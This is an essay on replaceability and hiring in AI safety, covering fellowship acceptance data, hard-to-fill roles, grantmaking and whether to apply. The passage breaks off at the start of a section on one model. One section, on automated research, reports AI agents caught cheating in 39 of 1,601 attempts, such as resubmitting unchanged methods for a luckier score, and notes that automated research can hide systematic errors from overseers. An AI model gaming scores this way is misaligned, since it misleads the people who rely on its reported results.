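Nobody seems to have followed a group of rejected AI safety applicants to find out what they did next. When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who "can't find better options". Some had already worked on AI safety. Kidd was arguing that MATS does more good than the alternatives open to its scholars, which gave him a reason to think those alternatives were poor, but he had also seen the applications.

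The closest available data is in MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, another unsigned analysis. Of the 567 summer 2026 applicants who had applied to an earlier round, 15.2% were ranked as worth admitting by at least one research stream, compared with 6.2% of the 1,633 first-time applicants. A third of those ranked went on the waiting list instead of getting an offer. If ranked returning applicants got offers at the same rate as other ranked applicants, about 10% of all returning applicants got one.

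According to the analysis, returning applicants did better mainly at the early screening, and mentors then saw little difference between them and first-timers. Its figures for empirical research, by far the most popular track, don't support this. About 49% of returning applicants to that track reached the mentors' review, compared with 31% of first-timers, or 1.6 times the rate. Mentors ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants they reviewed, compared with 14.6% of the first-timers, or 1.8 times the rate. The mentors' decisions therefore mattered at least as much as the screening. The returning applicants and first-timers who reached the mentors had almost the same average screening score, so the mentors must have been responding to something the score missed, such as another year of reading and research.

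These results suggest that a rejection often delays someone's entry instead of preventing it. But people who gave up after a first rejection aren't in the data, and those who try again are probably the keenest and the ones who came closest to getting in. MATS asked only whether someone had applied before, so it can't tell how close repeat applicants had come or whether they had turned down a place. The analysis recommends recording which round they applied to earlier and the result.

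Two years from now, MATS could ask those of the 63 on its waiting list who never got a place what they are doing, and ask the same of the people who only just got in. It could use the first group's answers to estimate s, the chance in the displacement-chain formula that a runner-up finds other work in the field. With 50 replies, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the 50% chance in the earlier table from the 90% chance. Comparing the two groups would also show how much getting a place had helped. MATS would still need to ask the runners-up who else had wanted the jobs they found, because s doesn't measure whether they displaced anyone.

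### Looking for work in 2026

Personal accounts describe some of what happens between a rejection and the next job. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant with no background in machine learning. The Astra fellowship and OpenAI's safety fellowship both rejected the applicant, as did eight of the nine MATS streams they tried, but the ninth accepted them. A follow-up after the first two rejections would have recorded this person as unsuccessful.

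Applications also take time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that its author spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application, including a coding assessment and a work test. If 2,000 unsuccessful applicants each spent only ten hours on one round, that would total 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Applicants can reuse some of that work, since programmes ask similar questions.

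Finding paid AI safety work can take longer for people who aren't researchers. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, describes six months in which she treated her paid work as a web designer like a side project. She volunteered to redesign one AI safety organization's website and part of another's, took courses and followed advice she got at a conference. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract. Unlike B, she was looking for freelance work and wasn't a finalist who had narrowly missed a post. But B might have to do much the same if she had no research fellowship to apply to.

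Someone replying to Marais had watched talented professionals spend months learning and volunteering, then leave for other sectors. One of her mentors was leaving because she needed an income. The commenter asked whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty rather than those who could contribute most. If so, uB depends partly on B's savings. Two equally able runners-up may have very different prospects if one can live for a year without a salary and the other has children to support.

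These accounts don't show how common each outcome is, because people who eventually succeed have a story that others want to read, while those who leave the field mostly stop writing on its forums. But the accounts do make AGB's older worry plausible in the current market. B may eventually find something useful after spending a year on applications and unpaid work.

### Passing finalists to other employers

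An employer choosing between finalists A and B learns a good deal about B, but usually makes no further use of that information after rejecting B. A memo written for the 2025 Meta Coordination Forum, the gathering whose attendees answered the 2024 survey, urged organizations to share their finalists. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people move into this kind of work, runs a directory of candidates that other employers can search. An organization can include a link in its rejection emails to finalists, and those who join the directory are listed as recommended by that organization.

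The directory held more than 200 such candidates from over 40 organizations, but High Impact Professionals didn't know of anyone who had been hired specifically because of the recommendation. It pointed out that most of the candidates had joined only that year and that it often hears about hires months or years late, so the scheme may have worked better than it appears.

Training programmes do something similar in a less organized way. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, examined rejection letters from more than 20 programmes. Almost all advised people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot's beginner courses, which are little use to finalists who have already taken them. Horizon, which places people in policy jobs, did much more for its best unsuccessful applicants. It invited them to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington,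 gave them $400 toward having their applications reviewed and put them on lists of recommended talent. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, had seven versions of its letter and encouraged overqualified applicants to teach.

The post suggests that programmes could also refer candidates they narrowly reject directly to one another, and reports that a shared database is already in development. It raises doubts about whether programmes would trust each other's judgment or have the staff time, and about whether a database would comply with privacy law. One commenter received invitations to apply for jobs because she had ticked the boxes allowing employers to share her data, so some sharing already happens.

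Sharing could make selection more accurate as well as faster. Suppose two employers assess the same candidate, each assessment has a correlation of 0.4 with how well she would perform, and their errors are independent. The average of the two then has a correlation of

(0.4 + 0.4)/√(2 + 2 × 0.16) = 0.53,

because the two assessments correlate with each other at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. An employer would normally have to add several more tests to improve that much. The benefit is smaller if both ask the same interview questions or rely on the same referee.

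Whether sharing raises uB is less clear. If every post in the field is a fixed slot that someone good will fill anyway, a recommendation that gets B a job takes it from another candidate, C, and just as many people go without a post. The field then gains only if B is better than C. Sharing adds much more when it leads B to a post that would have stayed empty. Suppose she has a 40% chance of finding such a post, worth $400,000 a year, and a recommendation raises that chance to 50%. The expected value of her redeployment rises from $160,000 to $200,000 a year, and the value A adds by taking the original job rises by the same amount, from $260,000 to $300,000.

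A recommendation could also save time. If it gets B into an otherwise empty post four months sooner, the field makes a one-time gain of about $133,000 worth of her work, even if she would have found the post eventually. It takes only a line in an email and some of another employer's attention. On the same assumptions, if two of the 200 people in the directory filled posts that would otherwise have stayed empty for a year, they would produce $800,000 of value. Employers that have searched for months without finding anyone therefore have the most to gain from a list of finalists, but it will help them only if it includes people with the skills they lack.

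## Which AI safety roles are hard to fill

A list of 200 good finalists may not include anyone who can do a particular job, because most jobs have several requirements and few people meet them all. Role specificity is how narrow the combination of skills, credentials, location and trust is that a role demands. Suppose a government institute advertises for someone to write technical standards for AI models, and 400 people apply. If 10% of them have the technical skill, 20% of those have policy experience, and 30% of those have the right citizenship or security clearance, the number of qualified applicants is

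400 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 2.4,

or about two. If the institute asked only for the technical skill, it would have 40.

### How requirements combine

The multiplication works because each percentage is a share of the people who met the previous requirement. An outsider is more likely to know the percentages for the whole pool, and multiplying those assumes that the requirements are independent. If 10% of all 400 applicants have the technical skill, 20% have policy experience and 30% have the right citizenship, the number with all three could be from zero to 40.

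Some requirements tend to go together. People who have worked for a government are usually its citizens, so perhaps seven of the eight applicants with both technical skill and policy experience would meet the citizenship rule, instead of two or three. Others conflict. Someone who learned Mandarin by living in China for ten years may have more trouble getting a clearance, and someone who has spent a career in engineering has had less time to work in policy. If only 5% of the technical applicants have policy experience, the expected number of qualified people falls from 2.4 to 0.6.

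A candidate who meets every requirement may not be the only one who does. If each of the other 399 applicants independently has a 0.6% chance of qualifying, the chance that none of them does is 0.994^399, or about 9%. If half the qualified people wouldn't accept the salary, the chance that no other qualified applicant would take the job rises to 30%. If half of the rest wouldn't move to the capital, it rises to 55%.

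With so few qualified people, the gap between the best two also tends to be wider. If ability is normally distributed, the best candidate is on average 1.13 standard deviations ahead of the second best when there are two candidates, and 0.36 ahead when there are 100. Suppose the average qualified person produces $350,000 of value a year, output varies as much as it does in other complex jobs, and the employer's assessments correlate at 0.4 with performance. The expected gap between the employer's top two choices is then about $76,000 a year with two qualified candidates and $24,000 with 100.

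The time it takes to find a replacement can matter more than the gap. If A would stay for T years and the employer would need t years to find B, who does nothing else of value, A adds

T × vA − (T − t) × vB = T(vA − vB) + t × vB.

In the worked example, A produces $500,000 a year and B would produce $400,000. If A stays two years and finding B would take six months, A adds $400,000 over the two years, or $200,000 a year, which is twice what she would add if B could start immediately.

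### Junior and senior researchers

Would-be junior researchers are plentiful, since fellowships alone may turn out more than 2,000 people in 2026, but few jobs are advertised for them. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles that eight AI safety organizations were advertising on June 17. Only about four (6%) were open to early-career applicants, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern" or "junior" or the description asked for no more than two years' experience. About 32 (46%) had explicitly senior titles, such as director or chief of staff.

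The sample includes only organizations that publish machine-readable job listings, and nearly half the titles did not indicate seniority. Just 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four. Anthropic's public listings had almost the same share of early-career roles, but most of those jobs aren't in safety.

AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that the count probably understates how hard it is to enter the field, because organizations fill many senior posts without advertising them. But organizations may also hire juniors without advertising, straight from fellowships where they have seen the candidates work. A count made on one day also overrepresents jobs that take longer to fill. If a senior post stays open for six months and a junior one for two, an organization that hires equal numbers of each will have three senior openings for every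 junior one on a typical day. On that assumption, the sample's eight-to-one ratio would mean fewer than three senior hires for each junior one.

An advertised junior post therefore rarely stays empty, and the person hired probably beat someone almost as good. Senior posts are harder to fill. BlueDot, a training organization, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers mainly struggled to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. A research lead, for instance, should be able to choose a question, organize the work, publish the result and explain it to different audiences. An engineering lead should have managed and expanded a team before and should be able to help a junior colleague who is stuck.

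These descriptions combine several employers' answers, and BlueDot doesn't report how many managers gave each answer. BlueDot also runs the introductory course it recommends to readers, so it has an incentive to believe that capable people mainly lack knowledge of the field. But its main finding agrees with what MATS Research heard about the shortage of supervisors.

Research managers plan projects, keep them on schedule and help researchers with problems. They may not need to be outstanding researchers themselves, so more people could fill the role than could be research leads. But leaving either post empty can do similar harm, because the organization may have to turn away junior staff it could otherwise have hired.

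### Information security

Ordinary companies employ many security engineers, so the basic skill isn't rare. It is harder to find one who also understands the particular risks of AI and will accept a small nonprofit's salary. The organizations BlueDot spoke to had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies.

A security engineer may therefore be much more replaceable at an AI company than at a nonprofit, even though nearly half of AI companies' openings on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for security skills. If the company would otherwise have hired someone 80% as good, she adds a fifth of what she produces there, whereas she adds everything she produces at a nonprofit that would have left its post empty. Her work at the company would then have to be more than five times as valuable as her work at the nonprofit to make the company job the better choice.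 It might be, since the company holds the models that thieves want, but the number of openings doesn't show that it is.

AI systems that find software flaws on their own may create more work for defenders while also letting each defender do more. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger, and so whether security engineers will be more or less scarce in two years.

### Government and policy posts

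Government employers can't waive legal requirements. A post may be open only to citizens or to people who can get a security clearance. Some posts also require a law or policy degree, and many require living in Washington or Brussels. Someone eligible for a job in one country may be ineligible for the same job in another, so a worldwide surplus of policy researchers doesn't help a ministry that can hire only its own country's citizens.

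80,000 Hours published a survey in 2025 of 38 leaders of AI safety organizations. The leaders found it hardest to hire potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Hundreds of millions of people are European citizens, so the last group is scarce only because it requires both citizenship and knowledge of AI. The published summary doesn't give the number of respondents who named each group.

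Some of these shortages could ease fairly quickly. According to the survey, one to three years of policy experience is plenty to start having an impact. People can gain some of that experience by studying legislation, responding to public consultations and building relationships. For roles outside technical research, several respondents thought a talented person with a relevant skill could learn enough about AI from a single course or fellowship. A technical researcher with no experience of government may be closer to qualifying for a policy post than they think.

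A ministry that can't find the ideal person will often appoint someone who meets the formal requirements but knows little about AI, rather than leave the post empty. If that person is a lawyer new to the subject who would produce $150,000 of value a year, and A would produce $500,000, A adds $350,000 a year. An existing security clearance can also increase the value A adds, because A can start sooner. Suppose B is a strong candidate who would produce $400,000 a year but must first wait nine months for vetting, while A is already cleared. Over two years A would produce $1 million and B $500,000, so A adds $250,000 a year. If both could start at once, A would add $100,000 a year.

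But someone with a rare combination of qualifications usually has other good options, which raises oA, the value of what she gives up. If A would otherwise take an equally valuable post at another agency, and that post would also have stayed empty without her, then she is valuable to the field in either post, but it makes no difference which one she chooses.

### Operations and field-building

Operations staff handle money, contracts, hiring and the other work that keeps an organization running. An organization can usually hire an accountant or a lawyer from outside the field. A chief of staff, whose skills 80,000 Hours calls organization-building, is harder to find because the job requires experience and usually an understanding of the organization's priorities. People already in the field tend to be young, and experienced managers elsewhere mostly know little about AI safety.

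An empty senior operations post can delay other people's work. Suppose an organization has the money for two more researchers, each of whom would produce research worth $400,000 a year, but nobody has time to run the hiring round. If finding a head of operations takes six months, the organization loses $400,000 of research, plus the work the new head would have done. But an employer with good contacts may never notice a shortage of operations candidates. The leader of one small research organization, who had just filled a post through a referral, told interviewers that hiring operations staff wasn't a major problem.

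Some people who run AI safety talent programmes report that a research opening often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while an opening for a generalist, such as a programme manager, may attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the core requirements. They were launching a programme to train generalists, so they had a reason to emphasize the shortage. They also counted applicants without enough knowledge of AI safety as unqualified, a requirement that others dispute.

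If the figures are right, the employer could easily lose every qualified candidate. Suppose A is one of three, and each of the other two has a 50% chance of taking another job before the employer can hire them. There is a 25% chance that both are gone, so A has a 75% chance of displacing someone and adds, on average, $500,000 − 0.75 × $400,000 = $200,000 a year. With 30 qualified candidates, the employer would almost certainly have someone else to hire, and A would add about $100,000.

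### Grantmaking

Grantmakers decide which projects a funder should support and increasingly look for people to start new ones. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, May 2026) described hiring at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. When a strong candidate turned down an offer, the organization often ended up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one. It routinely finished hiring rounds with fewer people than planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

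This almost directly answers what an employer would do without a particular candidate, and it suggests that someone with an offer often displaces nobody. It comes from a recruitment post, so its author has a reason to stress how much each applicant matters. But an employer has no obvious reason to claim falsely that it routinely leaves places unfilled.

The post also estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in her first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Her counterfactual value is the benefit of spending that money sooner and perhaps better, since without her, according to lukeprog, it would usually sit in an account for another year. If a dollar does 10% less good when spent a year later, delaying $30 million by a year is equivalent to losing $3 million. At 2% less good, the loss is $600,000. If the best projects won't be ready until next year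 anyway, the delay may do no harm.

The writer Scott Alexander asked why any of the money had to wait. He named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. In reply, lukeprog gave several reasons a good organization might lack money. It might want to rely less on one funder, its next project might be worth less than other uses of the money, or it might be waiting for a grantmaker with time to review it. Another grantmaker would clearly help only in the last case. But lukeprog expected new staff to spend much of their time working out what the field lacked and finding founders, which takes longer than judging applications.

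Marcus Abramovitch doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers. He estimated by extrapolation that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety, and he took a figure of about 50 full-time grantmakers from a post by Julian Hazell, who has also hired for such roles. That makes 28 people per grantmaker, or about three organizations of typical size, which seemed to him a light load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the number of grantmakers was better compared with the number of people who could be working on AI safety if funded. Abramovitch answered that if money was plentiful and projects were scarce, some grantmakers should perhaps leave to run projects themselves.

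An earlier comment by Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical research at the same funder, partly supports both sides. He agreed that difficulty hiring technical grantmakers had held back the funder's grants, but when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Another such grantmaker would therefore have added less than the unspent money suggested, unless she could also create good projects.

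As with researchers, Coefficient Giving can take on only so many early-career grantmakers before it needs more managers. Hazell also thought experienced people were scarcer, though he didn't think every grantmaker had to be senior. The shortage described in the post may therefore not apply equally to graduates.

### Do employers create the shortage?

Alexander also complained more broadly that organizations announce they desperately need people, thousands of very smart people put a lot of effort into applying, and the organizations then want none of them. He had mostly stopped urging friends to apply, even when they seemed suitable. He had understood Hazell to mean that grantmakers needed about six years' experience, and thought advertisements should say so. lukeprog replied that generalist grantmaking roles often suited people straight from university and named four colleagues as examples.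 Another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

Experienced outsiders also have trouble entering the field. In *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and operations described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. The interviewees had chosen to attempt it, so they probably found it less daunting than people who never tried. If employers recognize only experience gained inside a small field, they will run short of experienced people even if many exist outside it.

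Employers say they need people who know the field and whom they can trust, which is why they rely so much on references. A programme manager in a small organization may make strategic decisions every week. Some people who hire for these posts say that newcomers take months to learn enough to make those decisions well, and that some never do. A manager at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects disagreed and said that a really good programme manager can learn a new field in two or three weeks.

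The disagreement about learning time matters because employers also lose time by waiting. Suppose an insider and an outsider would each produce $400,000 a year once they know the field, and both would leave two years from now. The outsider can start today, but finding the insider takes six months, which leaves him time to produce $600,000. If the outsider produces nothing while she learns, she produces about $777,000 if learning takes three weeks and $600,000 if it takes six months. So, if they are equally skilled, the employer should hire the outsider whenever she can learn the field faster than it can find an insider. The employer should also subtract from her output the time colleagues spend teaching her and any damage from poor decisions she makes before she understands the work.

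BlueDot's interviews suggest that some employers already accept experience from outside AI safety if candidates have a strong record on similar projects and can show that they have thought seriously about AI risk. Experience in the field matters more for some roles than for others. A finance director who starts with familiar work might be able to spend six months learning the field, but someone who must choose the organization's research projects in her first week would not have that time. Employers could check their judgment by having reviewers grade work tests without knowing which candidates already work in the field.

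An unnecessary requirement doesn't make the person who meets it more replaceable. If an organization would leave the post empty rather than consider an able outsider, A adds the full $500,000 by taking it, even if the organization is wrong to rule the outsider out. But someone who persuades the organization to consider outsiders could get the post filled without A, who could then work elsewhere.

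### When the next-best candidate is software

An employer that can't find a researcher may soon use AI systems for part of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to make other models behave better. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the newer title limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

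The paper covers ten such failures, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. After a monitoring system approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results, so each could build on what the others had tried.

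For each benchmark, or standard test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which is zero if any result is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The researchers also threw out methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

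The agents' best methods improved behaviour on all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human idea.

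Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But the agents' figure averages the best results of several runs, while the human figure averages the ideas of six people. The same post reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Whether that means 20 percent or 20 percentage points, the best human idea closed around 60 to 70% of the gap.

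The paper warns against treating this as a direct comparison. The people submitted one idea each time and couldn't test and revise it, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas than the participants. Chen and colleagues present the results as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing what to measure, agents searching for promising methods, and people improving the best ones.

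In a further test, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, so someone whose main contribution to such a project would be a good initial idea may be quite replaceable. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which agents also outperformed human researchers on a clearly defined problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision.

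Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of the chips that trained the models, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. A salary of $150,000 would pay for 37,500 agent-hours, enough to run four agents day and night for a year. This comparison leaves out the cost of staff to build the tests, check the results and catch agents that break the rules. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly mild, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

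Clear tests made all of this possible, but much safety work lacks them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that on tasks people can't easily check, automated research may look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company could then wrongly believe it had made a model safe. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research. So software is a good substitute for a junior researcher who would spend her time improving scores on known tests, but a much worse one for the person who decides whether those tests measure the right thing.

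Software also differs from a human runner-up because an organization that hires A can still use it. If the organization would otherwise have used agents alone, A adds however much more it achieves with her and the agents together. Suppose agents would produce $300,000 of useful work a year unsupervised, and $600,000 if a good researcher caught their mistakes. A adds $300,000 by checking their work, plus whatever else she does. But if the organization would otherwise have hired B, who would have raised the agents' output to $540,000, A's checking adds only $60,000. Agents may therefore increase an organization's need for a researcher while leaving any one researcher easy to replace.

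AI agents can't hold a security clearance or meet a citizenship requirement, and a funder may not want to rely on an agent to judge whether a founder can be trusted. If agents take over more of the research whose results can be measured, the roles that stay hard to fill may be those whose requirements have least to do with running experiments. A junior researcher choosing what to learn next could ask an employer which parts of the job it already gives to agents, and who it trusts to judge their results when they look too good.

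## Whether to hold back an application

Some people who could do AI safety work never apply because they expect to be replaceable. *Hiring avoid the candidate bystander effect*, a post addressed to employers in effective altruism, describes a conversation its author has about once a week, in which someone says they won't apply to an organization because better people probably will, or because being slightly better than the alternative would change very little. One reader replied that such worries had kept them from applying for any job in the movement for many years.

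Whether an applicant is right to hold back depends on which decision they face. Applying usually takes an evening, and the applicant can still turn down an offer later. Accepting an offer may displace the runner-up, so the equation for the value of a hire matters at that stage. Leaving a job to search for another means giving up months of pay and useful work before any employer has shown interest.

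Michael and Akash argue in *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* that people spend too long asking whether they would want a job, when they only have to decide whether to complete the next stage of the application. They estimate that the initial form takes 30 to 120 minutes. Most applications end in rejection, so most of the time spent thinking about whether to want the job is wasted.

### The case for holding back

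If A expects someone better to apply, her own application will probably change nothing, and it might lead the employer to hire the wrong person. It also takes up the time of busy people. Michael and Akash estimate that an employer needs about ten minutes to mark a two-hour work test. That is very little for one applicant, but marking 2,000 tests would take one person about two months of full-time work.

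If the staff don't have two months, they will read each application less carefully. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants and its assessments correlate 0.4 with performance. The person it hires should then be 1.0 standard deviation better than the average applicant. With 200 applicants and equally good assessments, the hire should be 1.1 standard deviations better. But if less careful reading lowers the correlation to 0.35, the figure is 0.96, slightly worse than with 100 applicants.

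Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary labour markets. Horton and Vasserman, in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, point out that a job-seeker ignores the employer's gain from a good match, which leads to too few applications, and also ignores the people she crowds out, which leads to too many. In one of their examples, an applicant's suitability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the employer hires the best of n people. The expected suitability of the person hired is n/(n + 1), so the last applicant to join adds

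n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/n = 1/[n(n + 1)].

An applicant who credits herself with everything she would produce if hired multiplies that output, n/(n + 1), by her 1/n chance of being the best, and gets 1/(n + 1), which is n times too much. If a perfect match were worth $500,000, the tenth applicant would add about $4,500 but think she was adding about $45,000. An applicant who counts only the gap over the runner-up avoids this error, and may still find that $4,500 is a good return on an evening's work.

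Experimental evidence suggests that some jobs attract too many applicants. *Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024) reports an experiment in an online market for remote work such as programming and data entry. The website hid half of about 46,000 job posts from new applicants after 50 applications or five days. Employers could reopen a post by pressing one button, but only about 7% did. Applications fell by 11%, with no discernible effect on whether anyone got the job or how well the match turned out.

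The cap mainly kept out people who applied late to crowded posts, whatever their ability, and many freelancers can do data entry. An AI safety post for which only two of 400 applicants qualify is very different, because losing one of them may leave the employer with only one qualified candidate. The experiment also let employers decide whether they needed more applicants, whereas a candidate who withdraws on her own doesn't give the employer that choice.

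Showing job-seekers how many people have already applied for each vacancy may be a better remedy for crowding. Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026), in *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*, found that showing these counts increased applications overall and shifted them toward vacancies with few applicants. AI safety employers could easily publish such counts, although a count of all applicants doesn't show how many are qualified.

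### What the employer can see

An applicant knows her own record but can only guess at her rivals', while the employer can compare everyone who applied. *Hiring avoid the candidate bystander effect* reports no sign that the people who hold back are less skilled than others. People are also bad at predicting which jobs will suit them. One person in the discussion of Michael and Akash's post applied for about 20 roles in 2019 and got two offers, both for jobs that had seemed a poor fit. One of the organizations had decided to change the role to suit the applicant.

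If employers could judge candidates perfectly, anyone worse than the runner-up would get no offer, so an extra application could only improve the result. When assessments are imperfect, an applicant with no special knowledge of her own ability still improves the result on average by applying. By the earlier estimate, the person chosen from 100 applicants adds about $23,000 a year, even on the gap view, so one applicant's 1% chance of being chosen is worth about $230 for each year she would stay.

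A large number of applicants doesn't make applying pointless either, because a larger pool can make the best candidate less replaceable. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) also found this.

Employers lose out if many capable people withdraw at once. Suppose half of 100 equally promising applicants hold back out of modesty. If assessments correlate with performance at 0.4, the expected performance of the person hired falls from 1.0 to 0.9 standard deviations above average. Given how much performance varies in complex jobs, that costs the employer about $17,000 a year. The loss is greater if the people who worry about displacing others are also the ones who care most about the work. If every committed candidate holds back, the employer has to hire an indifferent one, who in the evaluations job described earlier produces $100,000 a year less than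 a committed one with the same skills.

Application forms can discourage the same people. A reader of Michael and Akash's post complained that organizations ask enormous questions at the first stage, and that these questions are most daunting to the people who have thought about them most. The reader probably wasn't going to apply for several jobs because one form asked how best to spend $10 million on improving the long-term future.

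Michael and Akash guess that employers would be glad to hear from anyone with at least a 2% chance of being a great fit and a 10% chance of accepting an offer. An application can also be useful after a rejection. Someone who hired for Open Philanthropy wrote that they regularly searched its past applicants to help other organizations fill posts. One rejected applicant joined a think tank this way and soon afterwards had a very influential role in the White House.

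### When the employer gets it wrong

An applicant may have good reason to think she is weaker than she looks. Suppose she knows that she would perform as well as the average of 100 applicants. If the correlation between the employer's assessments and job performance is 0.4, she has about a 0.6% chance of getting the offer by luck. If she accepts it, she displaces someone about 0.8 standard deviations better, who would have produced about $130,000 more a year. Her application therefore does about $800 of harm, on average, for each year she would stay in the job.

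But nobody knows herself that well. Suppose instead that A's opinion of herself is exactly as accurate as the employer's assessment, and that the two make independent errors. Her expected performance, in standard deviations above average, is then

r × (employer's score + her own score)/(1 + r²).

If A rates herself as average and the employer gives her the top score of 2.51, she should perform 0.4 × 2.51/1.16 = 0.87 above average. The runner-up, with a score of 2.15, should perform 0.4 × 2.15 = 0.86 above average, so A does no harm by applying and accepting. She would do harm only if she rated herself below average and could judge this about as well as the employer can. People with impostor syndrome can't judge themselves that well. An applicant with a specific worry, such as having had help with the work test, can tell the employer.

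Employers can also choose the wrong candidate by ignoring what candidates would do otherwise. In the case based on Dickens's argument, the world loses $200,000 a year if A takes the job, because she could do good elsewhere and B couldn't. A can prevent this loss by declining the offer, so it is a reason for her to think carefully before accepting. It is a reason to hold back her application only if she already knows she would decline.

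Applying and then declining an offer has a downside, because the runner-up may have found another job in the meantime. A reader of Michael and Akash's post found it hard to disappoint people and feared staying in an application process too long. One reply was that a 75% chance of dropping out divides the value of an application by four, which often still leaves plenty of value.

A candidate may also want to leave a job to people who care more about its cause. *Replaceability with differing priorities* argues that this can help her advance her own priorities rather than those of the people she would displace. Suppose A cares most about animal welfare but takes an AI safety job that would have gone to B, who joins another AI safety organization instead. Much of the benefit of A's choice then goes to AI safety through B's work, and A might have done better to join an animal charity. In theory,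 A could apply to the organizations whose causes she supports least, to push their committed candidates elsewhere, but the post rejects this because she would have to mislead employers about her priorities.

### After an offer

Ollie Base, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, helped build the 2024 employer survey. Based on its results, he suggested that people with an offer from an organization they consider impactful shouldn't give much weight to the idea that the next candidate would do as much good or more, unless they have reason to think their situation is unusual. He acknowledged that the survey was small and difficult, but said its answers matched his experience of hiring.

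Base is right that A shouldn't assume the runner-up is her equal, but the typical respondent's second choice was worth 75 to 80% as much as the first. On the gap view, A therefore adds only a fifth to a quarter of what she produces. This may not affect her decision if her alternative does nothing for AI safety, but it can reverse the decision if she has two offers. Suppose she would produce $500,000 a year in a post where B would produce $400,000, and $300,000 in another post that would otherwise stay empty. On the gap view, she adds $100,000 by taking the first post and $300,000 by taking the second.

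She may not know which situation she is in. One reader answered Base by suggesting that candidates ask about replaceability if they can do so sensitively. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* also recommends talking to the hiring manager, and says the question is unlikely to hurt an application and might help. In the discussion of *Hiring avoid the candidate bystander effect*, someone replied to the reader who had stopped applying that organizations would sometimes say there was no runner-up.

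Finding out whether B would take the $500,000 post could be worth a lot. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B is ready to take it and that nobody is. She then expects to add ($100,000 + $500,000)/2 = $300,000 a year there, the same as in the other post. If she emails to ask and gets an accurate answer, she can take the $500,000 post if nobody else would fill it and the other post if B would. She then expects to add ($500,000 + $300,000)/2 = $400,000 a year, which is $100,000 more than she would expect to add without asking.

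The most useful question is what the employer would do if she said no. A manager should know whether the organization would make another offer, start a new search or leave the post empty. The manager knows much less about how well B would have done the job, because a lead in the scores overstates the likely lead in job performance. One recruiter had filled only two posts, with very different results. In one round there was a clear first and second choice, and the organization made offers to both. In the other, two or three people tied for first, and the recruiter never found out whether the organization had chosen well.

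Managers also want their first choice to accept, so an admission that the runner-up was very close is more believable than a claim that nobody else came near. The manager usually can't say what B will do next or whom she might displace. The chain view depends on both, so A would still have to estimate them from the state of the field.

### MacKinlay's model of excess applications

Even if each application is harmless, too many people might give up useful work to look for AI safety jobs. MacKinlay's *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models this using the example of Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity. She is considering spending up to six months without pay while she applies for AI safety jobs.

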